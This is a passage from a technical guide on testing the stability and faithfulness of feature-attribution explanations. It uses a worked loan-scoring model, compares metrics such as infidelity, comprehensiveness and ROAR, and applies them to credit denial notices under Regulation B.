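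These objections don't rule out a narrower requirement. An explanation may change as much as the model's behaviour does, but changes far beyond that are a sign of error. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large at some point nearby. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the changes in the model's score that an attribution predicts and the changes that occur.

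This also explains why moderate smoothing can help. On images of handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the maximum sensitivity of a simple gradient explanation from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The benefit was smaller for a related version of the explanation on ordinary photographs, where sensitivity fell by about half but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and ask whether its explanation should include the noisy pixels. A developer looking for faults would want to see them, but someone using the model to learn about the world would want only the evidence that the model uses consistently. For the second purpose, an explanation may need to be more stable than the model, and so leave out some of what the model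 does.

The case for stability is stronger when only the seed changes. The model, the input and the question are the same, so if one run gives delinquency a Shapley value of 3 and another gives 2, at least one is wrong. Two autoencoders trained with different seeds may learn different features. Both may be useful descriptions, but neither supports the claim that its features are the ones the model uses. In both cases, a single run is weak evidence. Agreement between runs shows that the result does not depend on the seed, but a biased method can give the same wrong answer every time.

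When judging trustworthiness, stability works best for finding explanations that nobody should rely on yet. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) train a system to withhold a prediction when its explanation is poor. In their benchmark tests, an explanation counts as good only if it is stable, faithful and plausible, and they label the least stable 10% of explanations as poor. A fixed share like this will sometimes reject a correct explanation of a model whose behaviour changes abruptly, so a person should check whether the behaviour changed before discarding the explanation.

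### Reporting stability

A tester can report stability in six steps:

1. State the method, its settings, the reference input and the number of samples. Say which of these stay fixed in each test.
2. Repeat the explanation with different seeds and report how often the top reasons change. If 30 runs all agree, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 10%.
3. Make small, realistic changes to the input, and put the features on comparable scales first. Report the average and the largest change in the explanation, each beside the change in the model's score. Treat cases where the decision changed separately.
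4. Recompute the explanation for every reference input that the intended user might reasonably choose, and give the range for each feature.
5. Retrain the model if the claim is about the data or the world. A claim about one deployed model does not need this step.
6. Compare the result with a second method that answers the same question, and report the agreement expected by chance. Do not average methods that answer different questions.

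Computing exact Shapley values for the loan notice removes any variation between seeds. Across the three reference applicants, the contribution of delinquency stays at 3 and that of inquiries at 2.5, but the contributions of short history and high utilisation each range from 0 to 4. The lender should therefore report the last two as a joint contribution of 4, which would put them at the top of the notice.

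## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

If an explanation attributes a loan refusal to delinquency, a tester can remove the delinquency from the application, run the model again and see whether the score falls. Most tests of faithfulness similarly change the input based on the explanation and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, proposed two such tests to avoid relying on human judgement.

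### The main formulas

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for the input x, φ(i) is the attribution of feature i, and R is the set of features named in the explanation (usually the top k features for an attribution). "Removing" a feature means replacing its value with the reference input's value or, in a text, deleting the word.

DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures for rationales as part of ERASER:

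comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because removing R should lower the score a lot if the model relied on it. Low sufficiency is good because keeping only R should lower the score very little if R was enough for the prediction. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and compare the result with a random ranking. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for the random ranking, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. LIME did best of the three methods on both measures, but its agreement with the passages people had marked was barely better than random (0.280 against 0.259). Attention weights matched the marked passages best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three.

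The deletion and insertion curves in *RISE* use the whole ranking of features. For deletion, the tester removes features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and plots the model's score after each step. A good ranking makes the score drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, the tester starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, and a larger area is better.

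The other two measures use the sizes of the attributions. Yeh and colleagues have the tester choose a distribution of changes to the input. If I(i) is the amount subtracted from feature i, then

infidelity = average over I of [ Σ I(i) φ(i) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

The sum is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts, and the inner bracket is the fall that occurs. Bhatt and colleagues compare the same two quantities by correlation, over random sets S that each contain n features:

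faithfulness correlation = correlation over S of [ Σ φ(i) for i in S ] with [ f(x) − f(x without S) ]

Doubling every attribution would leave this correlation unchanged but could greatly increase infidelity.

### Three attributions and three winners

The loan model shows how far these tests can disagree. Attribution A gives each factor the fall in the score when that factor alone is removed. Attribution B uses the Shapley values, and attribution C uses the Shapley values for the reference applicant with high utilisation. An auditor tests all three in log-odds against the reference applicant with no adverse factors.

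| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions of H, U, D, I | 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | 4, 0, 3, 2.5 |
| Top two factors | H and U | D and I | H and D |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 5.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

A is best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness.

To measure infidelity, the auditor removes one factor at a time, each with equal probability. The actual falls are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which A matches exactly. B is wrong by 2 for both H and U, so its infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. C is wrong by 4 for U alone, so its infidelity is 16 / 4 = 4.

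To measure comprehensiveness, the auditor starts with the full gap of 9.5 between the score and the reference, then removes the top two factors. Without H and U, the score is 5.5 above the reference, a fall of 4. Without D and I, it is 4 above, a fall of 5.5. Without H and D, it is 2.5 above, a fall of 7, because U adds nothing without H and only inquiries still contribute.

To test sufficiency, the auditor keeps only the top two. H and U give 4, which is 5.5 short of the full gap. D and I give 5.5, which is 4 short. H and D give 3, which is 6.5 short, because H adds nothing without U.

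The tests disagree because H and U interact. If every factor added a fixed amount, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of any rationale would sum to 9.5, so a rationale that beat another on one measure would also beat it on the other. The sum is still 9.5 for A and B, but it is 13.5 for C because C's rationale splits the interacting pair. The 4 points disappear both when the auditor removes H and when the auditor keeps H without U, so splitting the pair improves comprehensiveness and worsens sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the same three tests can also pick three different winners in another four-feature model.

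The settings of a single test can matter as much as the choice of test. Yeh and colleagues prove that the kind of removal determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. A has the lowest when the auditor removes single features, and B when the auditor removes random groups with the weights used for Shapley values. If the auditor removes all four factors at once, any attribution that sums to 9.5 scores a perfect 0. B and C both do, while A sums to 13.5 and scores 4² = 16.

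Faithfulness correlation changes in a similar way with the number of factors removed together:

| Factors removed together | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | −0.75 | −0.21 |
| Two | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

A's correlation falls from perfect to negative because A predicts that removing H and U together will cause the largest drop in score of any pair (8), when it actually causes the smallest (4).

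The curves agree with the corresponding measures for rationales. The average height of the deletion curve is 4.6 for A, 4.0 for B and 3.5 for C, so C is best because it has the lowest curve. For insertion, the averages are 4.1, 4.7 and 3.6, so B is best because it has the highest. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related conflict on photographs, where deletion gives better scores to explanations that pick out a small, sharp region and insertion gives better scores to ones that are more spread out.

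All these numbers are exact, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement. An auditor has to choose the test based on what the explanation claims and what it is for.

### Altered inputs that the model was never trained on

The loan formula gives a meaningful score for all 16 possible applicants, but most models are not guaranteed to do so for every input. Suppose a lender's model uses both the number of late payments and the days since the last one. A tester who sets the number to 0 and leaves the days at 40 has described an applicant who cannot exist. The training data did not determine how the model should score such an applicant. If the score falls, the tester cannot tell whether the number of late payments mattered or the model was reacting to a strange input. Researchers call inputs like this out-of-distribution.

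In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so most of the original fall occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

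The same effect can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones at the top. Removing features in this order quickly lowered the original model's accuracy, as if the ranking were good. A retrained model lost no accuracy until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone and informative ones began to be removed.

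*Making Sense of Dependence* favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from a black image far from anything in the training data. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, SHAP and single-feature removal on 32 datasets and concluded that the scores seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distributions of its features. A good deletion score on one dataset is therefore a poor standard for judging scores on another.

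*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that testers should use altered inputs that resemble the training data. One way is to replace a removed feature with values that are realistic given the other features. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, and that it gives different Shapley values than using a fixed reference does, unless the features are independent.

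Realistic replacement values can also hide a feature's effect on the score. Suppose nearly all applicants with a delinquency also have recent inquiries. If a tester removes the inquiries from such an applicant's record and fills in a realistic value, that value will almost always include recent inquiries too, so the score hardly changes even though the formula adds 2.5 for them. A fixed reference value of no recent inquiries would reveal the 2.5, but the altered record would describe an unusual applicant.

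### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the model, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.
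4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

They applied this to 18 variants of explanation methods on three image collections, training five networks for each setting and more than a thousand in total. The three basic methods did no better than random pixels. One of them was Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the input being explained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did far better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single explanation, although it is one of the more stable methods.

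Later experiments on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, gave partly similar results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when Integrated Gradients or either of two other methods was used to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% were gone, but four methods did identify important pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly. It tested eight methods at five levels of removal, with three repetitions, which took 120 training runs. The amount of computation ruled out ImageNet.

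Retraining also produces a different model from the one that the explanation describes. Suppose a lender receives the same delinquency record from two credit bureaus and its model uses only the first. Removing the first record would change the model's decisions, but a retrained model would use the second and lose no accuracy, so the first record would look unimportant under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and look for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. ROAR is therefore a weak test of an explanation of one deployed model, but it is better suited to finding which features carry information.

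### Filling in the gaps less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the tester blanks it out. The retrained network can then classify the image by the position of the blank patch, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

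They express this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the correct class, M the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits the accuracy a retrained model can reach. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the shape of the mask. The third would offset the second, but it is zero when the altered image shows which pixels are missing, as it does when the gaps are filled with one fixed colour.

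Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD, solves this by making the gaps hard to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The rankings of explanation methods then depend much less on whether the tester removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. They also found that, with the gaps filled this way, skipping the retraining saves up to 99% of the computation without significantly changing the results.

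Leakage of this kind may explain why two rival methods scored slightly better on CIFAR-10 than the method proposed in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. The paper suggests that they did so only because their maps were smoother, and the difference disappeared when the proposed method's maps were smoothed.

ROAD is a clear improvement for images, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar. It is less useful to a lender, because the columns of a loan application have no neighbours to average. Its agreement with retraining shows only that it is a substitute that needs less computation, and retraining has its own faults.

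### Training the model to handle removals

A developer can avoid the problem by removing parts of the input during the original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with the language model Steerling-8B. During training, a mask symbol replaces a random share of the words, from none to all of them, and the model learns to restore the hidden words. Masking the words named in an explanation therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input.

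Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model also has a layer of labelled concepts, which makes up 4% of its parameters, so these figures reflect the whole design's effect on performance, not just that of the masking.

The approach helps only if the developer adopts it before training. It also doesn't resolve the disagreement between tests, since the loan model handles every removal correctly and a different explanation still scores best on each of the three tests. And a model that is good at restoring hidden words may guess a masked word from its context, so masking the word changes the output little even if the model uses it when it is visible.

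### Requiring the attributions to add up

Some researchers choose an explanation method by its mathematical properties, or axioms, instead of testing each explanation. The best-known axiom is completeness. It requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the reference (or its average score, if there are many references). Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy it. If the loan factors could vary continuously between 0 and 1, Integrated Gradients would give the same 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 as the Shapley values.

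Completeness prevents the double counting in A, whose attributions sum to 13.5 for a gap of 9.5. But B and C both sum to 9.5, so completeness can't be used to choose between them. It also rules out A, the only one of the three that correctly predicts the effect of removing each factor. An attribution can therefore satisfy completeness and still be wrong about every change an applicant might make. Integrated Gradients' poor results under ROAR support this, since that method satisfies completeness too.

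Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness guarantees little. Their theorems cover methods that also satisfy a second axiom, linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

To illustrate the idea of the proof, suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and the reference applicant earns $60,000. In an additive model, income contributes 3 to the risk score at $40,000 and 1 at $60,000, so every complete and linear method gives income an attribution of 3 − 1 = 2. The score could fall steadily as income rises in one such model, but rise until $45,000 and then fall in another. Earning $3,000 more would lower the applicant's risk score in the first model and raise it in the second, but the attribution is 2 in both.

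The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, and that at least some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model with that behaviour for which the feature's attribution equals that number.

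Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two claims, such as "more income raises the score" and "more income lowers it". Let specificity be the lowest chance of correctly accepting the first claim, over all models for which it is true. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of correctly rejecting it, over all models for which the second claim is true instead. The theorem states that

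specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

### How much the theorems rule out

Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but the theorem covers only complete and linear methods, questions about changes near the input, and the worst case over a large class of models. These methods might do better on networks trained on real data than in the worst case.

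Bilodeau and colleagues gave two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs in models that aren't contrived. They proved that for a simple family of one-feature models, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for the feature's effect at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

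People use Shapley values to predict the effects of small changes, although it is fair to argue that the values were only meant to divide up a gap. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in *Nature*, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a trial's entry criteria had no effect on the survival measure. Anyone who read C's zero for utilisation that way would be wrong about the loan model.

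Some cases escape the theorems. If the model is linear, common attribution methods describe it correctly. If the question is about a sufficiently small change, the gradient answers it. In other cases, a tester can skip the attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. To find out whether the output is sensitive to one feature, the tester tries n random values within a distance δ of the current one and checks whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If the model's slope is never steeper than L, this test never raises a false alarm, and

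sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. That is feasible for a small credit model but not for an image in which every pixel is a feature. The tester also needs to know L, and the altered inputs must still be realistic.

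Another option is to score some features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. The joint contribution of 4 for short history and high utilisation, reported alongside delinquency and inquiries, is a group attribution. It correctly predicts the effect of removing any combination of these groups, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency no longer conflict. It does not show the effect of changing only one feature in the pair, so an applicant who can lower their utilisation but not lengthen their credit history would still need someone to run the model with that one change.

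## Choosing a test when faithfulness tests disagree

On the loan model, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different attribution first, even though all the numbers were exact. Anyone choosing between explanations needs to know whether this also happens with real models and, if so, which test to use.

### How often tests disagree in practice

In an early study of the problem, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and scored four explanation methods on all 10,000 test images. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which outlines shapes in an image without using the network. One test removed the highest-ranked pixels first and rewarded a large fall in the network's score. Another removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and rewarded a small fall. The two tests ranked the methods in opposite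 orders. The edge detector was one of the two best on the second test because it gives low ranks to flat areas of colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information that the network uses.

Rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this consistency. It is 1 if a test ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest in this study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. A test can therefore rank a method first on average and still be a poor guide to which explanation of a particular image is better. When the researchers filled the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, a different method scored best on the first test. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present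 the results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three tests on five tabular datasets. The researchers started with correct explanations of a simple model and shuffled a growing share of them between inputs, which made the set steadily less faithful. The first test alters features in order of importance and tracks the model's loss of performance. It was the only one whose scores worsened steadily as the shuffling increased. The second, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), adds noise to the top features and measures how much the output changes. Its scores did not follow the shuffling consistently. The third compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the others, and its scores hardly changed until the researchers had shuffled more than half of the explanations.

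Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus among the tests, although the two that alter the input ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on every dataset. The third test gives higher scores to explanations that resemble the others, and the researchers acknowledge that this has no built-in notion of faithfulness. PGI's dependence on its settings is more worrying. On a dataset of spam emails, three versions of one explanation method each ranked first at different numbers of altered features. With one kind of noise, random scores did better than a real explanation.

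Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, checked whether faithfulness tests score a correct explanation as correct. They trained decision trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. For each prediction, they treated the pixels the tree had used as a perfect explanation.

| Test | Perfect score, according to the researchers | Black background | Textured background |
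|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (correlation, one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (regions removed in order) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

They conclude that these tests are not reliable enough for real use, which goes further than the experiment allows. The researchers could see which pixels a tree checked, but they had to choose how much weight to give each one. They used impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each branch. Impurity is a reasonable choice, but it does not predict how much the output will change when someone alters the pixel, which is what infidelity checks. Region perturbation need not reach 1 either, because it measures how far the output falls. The drop in both correlations on textured backgrounds is better evidence of a fault, since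 the researchers produced the explanations the same way both times.

Tests of written explanations also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests to language models' explanations of their answers to common-sense questions. The tests disagreed on 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model. In roughly two thirds of these cases, the explanation passed the first test and failed the second, so the tests disagreed partly because the second is stricter.

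The right explanation is usually unknown, so Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, propose MetaQuantus, a tool for examining tests without knowing it. The tool adds noise to the images or to the network's weights. A good test should give similar results when the noise is too weak to change the prediction, and clearly different results when it is strong enough to change it. MetaQuantus scores how well a test meets both requirements on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a version of the deletion curve, scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.48. With weak noise, faithfulness correlation gave an explanation method the same rank as before only about a third of the time, no better than ranking the three methods in the experiment at random.

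A high score from MetaQuantus shows that a test is reliable, but the test may not measure faithfulness. For example, a measure of sparseness, which never runs the model, scored 0.64.

### Three diagnoses

People may disagree about what faithfulness means. One person may call an explanation faithful if it matches the steps inside the model, and another if it correctly describes how the outputs respond to changes. They would have to settle this disagreement by argument, because more measurement would not help.

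Researchers may instead agree on what faithfulness means but leave details open, as engineers can agree that a bridge must be strong without knowing what will cross it. They then need to fill in the details to suit the use. Tests may also disagree because some give noisy or biased measurements of a quantity that everyone has agreed to measure. In that case, researchers need better tests.

All three can be true at once. If a little noise changes a test's rankings, that is a sign the test is unreliable. But unreliability cannot explain why the tests disagree on the loan model, because the calculations there contain no error.

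Shanklin and colleagues argue that details left open best explain why published tests differ. They rewrite eight tests in a common form, with three choices for each test: which comparisons to run, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. The table shows five of the eight.

| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Altered inputs from a chosen distribution | The score changes by the amount the attribution predicts | Average squared error |
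| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced by reference values | The score falls more for groups with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The score falls | Single result |
| PGI | The input with noise added to the top features | The score changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | The score stays high | Single result |

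Small differences in these choices can matter, even between comprehensiveness and PGI, which both disturb the features that an explanation marks as important. If a denial notice wrongly lists a factor that counted in the applicant's favour, removing that factor would raise the risk score. The notice would then look worse on comprehensiveness but could look better on PGI.

Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons for their diagnosis. All eight tests are based on the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. The rewritten tests also rank explanations exactly as the originals do, so the tests define different quantities rather than measuring the same one inaccurately. Finally, nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing exactly what it is supposed to show, and an attribution or rationale doesn't specify this. For example,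 the loan values 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 could be a forecast of how the score will change, an order of importance or a way to pick two reasons for a notice.

The last of these reasons is the most convincing. The tests share a standard of accuracy partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues selected them. Their common form includes only tests that use the model's scores in this way, so it leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and experiments that intervene inside a network. People who use those methods may well mean something else by faithfulness. For example, Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 and the account of two parallel paths both predict the correct answer to every sum. When Claude gets a sum right, its answer can't show which account is true, so someone who cares about the difference has to look inside the network.

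Faithfulness tests can still disagree when they examine a model's internals. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which circuit experiments often vary and finds that the results are highly sensitive to such details. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for single outputs. They also do not address how reliably a test measures the quantity it defines, so a well-chosen test still needs to be checked for this.

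### What a credit denial notice should claim

Shanklin and colleagues apply their three choices to credit denial notices in the United States. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

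No single method of choosing the reasons is required, but the interpretation gives two examples. In one, the lender names the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. In the other, the lender compares the applicant's scores with the average for all applicants. Both methods fit a traditional scorecard, in which every factor has its own points. They are harder to apply to the loan model, where short history and high utilisation have no separate points.

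Recent changes to the law have left this duty in place. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with other guidance. In April 2026 it removed the regulation's "effects test", which covered policies that are neutral on paper but discriminatory in effect. The notice requirement remains, as does the ban on treating people differently because of characteristics such as race. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither the statute's requirements nor the official interpretation they rely on has changed.

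Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo developed a procedure that first groups related features into factors a lender can describe to an applicant. The lender's notice then names the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure chooses the notice with the highest score on a particular version of faithfulness correlation. A high score on that version is therefore not independent evidence for the notice, because the procedure guarantees it.

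Nair and colleagues allow any approved reference applicant. They discuss options including a profile with very good values, a median profile and the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan. Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score. A notice explains why the applicant failed instead of passing, and one of the regulation's examples uses people who only just passed. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct an error.

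On the loan model, this choice can replace both reasons on the notice. The approved applicants nearest the limit of 6 score 5.5 above the applicant with no adverse factors, and they all have delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the lender compares against one who has only those two factors. The gap is then 4, and short history and high utilisation receive 2 each. Delinquency and inquiries receive nothing because both applicants have them, so the notice would list short history and high utilisation instead.

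But "close to the passing score" is also open to interpretation. An applicant with only short history and high utilisation scores 4 above the passing score and is approved. If the lender uses that applicant as the reference, delinquency receives 3 and inquiries 2.5, and the notice is the same as the original.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a similar reversal in simulated credit data. (Sudjianto also co-authored the Wells Fargo paper.) One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. They compared this applicant with two groups, using the same model both times. Delinquency contributed most to the gap between the applicant and a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but credit use contributed most when the comparison was with those who had more similar delinquency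 histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

**Joint effects.** With the original reference applicant, splitting the 4 points between short history and high utilisation leaves both off a notice that lists two reasons. Yet correcting either one would lower the score more than correcting delinquency or inquiries. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilisation figure were wrong, this notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

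There is also a good argument for splitting the 4 points between the two factors, since giving each the full 4 would count the same effect twice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Suppose the model added 4 points for a short history, high utilisation or both. For an applicant with both, correcting only one would not change the score, so this ranking would put both factors last even though together they account for 4 points of the gap.

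Shapley values would again be 2 and 2 in that case. They give both factors credit, but they don't show whether correcting one factor removes all 4 points or none of them, which an applicant needs to know to decide what to do.

Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. For this applicant, the case against sharing is stronger, because the notice should help people find errors and improve, and sharing leaves out the two most useful corrections. Reporting the pair as one reason would also avoid double counting. The lender could add that correcting either factor is enough, although Regulation B does not require that detail.

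### Choosing, justifying and reporting a test

Most of the work comes before anyone runs the test:

1. **Match the test to the claim.** Infidelity suits "the score will change by these amounts", comprehensiveness suits "the score depended on these factors" and sufficiency suits "these factors were enough".
2. **Choose the comparisons.** Name the reference and say which features change together. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and utilisation as one block, because changing one without the others would describe an impossible record.
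3. **Choose the favourable response and the combination.** Decide whether the score must fall, change in either direction or cross the limit for approval. An average is useful for comparing explanation methods, but each applicant receives only one notice, so a lender should also report how many notices fail.
4. **Justify each choice.** Shanklin and colleagues look for reasons in the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and its purpose. If these do not favour one option, run all the reasonable ones and report whether the result changes.
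5. **Check the test on the model in question.** Shuffle some correct explanations if any are available, add weak noise, and include random scores as a baseline. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compare tests partly by how often they rank a faithful explanation above a random one.
6. **Fix these choices before seeing the results, then report everything.** Give the settings, the variation between inputs and the results of other tests. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several tests, and Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the disagreements. A poor result counts against an explanation only if the test checks something that the explanation claims.

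For the two-reason loan notice, the report could read: "We removed one factor at a time to test whether correcting each factor named on the notice would lower this applicant's score at least as much as correcting any omitted factor. We chose this test because applicants use notices to find errors and decide what to improve. The notice naming delinquency and inquiries fails. Removing delinquency lowers the score by 3 and removing inquiries lowers it by 2.5, but removing either omitted factor lowers it by 4. A notice naming short history and high utilisation passes. It does worse than the first notice on comprehensiveness (4 against 5.5) and sufficiency (5.5 against 4), but those tests remove or keep both named factors together, and our claim is about correcting one factor at a time."

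## Running explanation methods where the right answer is known

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan model against its formula, but most models have no readable formula. Researchers therefore set up controls, cases where they know beforehand what an explanation method should find. They can erase what a model has learned, so that there is nothing to explain, or build in a known answer themselves.

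### Wiping out what the model learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for the maps that highlight influential pixels. In the first, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compares the new map with the original after each step. In the second, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

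Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the score responds to each pixel, passed both tests. GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, failed too.

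After the researchers had randomised several blocks of a photograph classifier, the bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map. The sizes of the scores still correlated with the original ones, but with signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The method roughly multiplies each pixel's value by a gradient, so the outline of the image remains even if the gradient is random.

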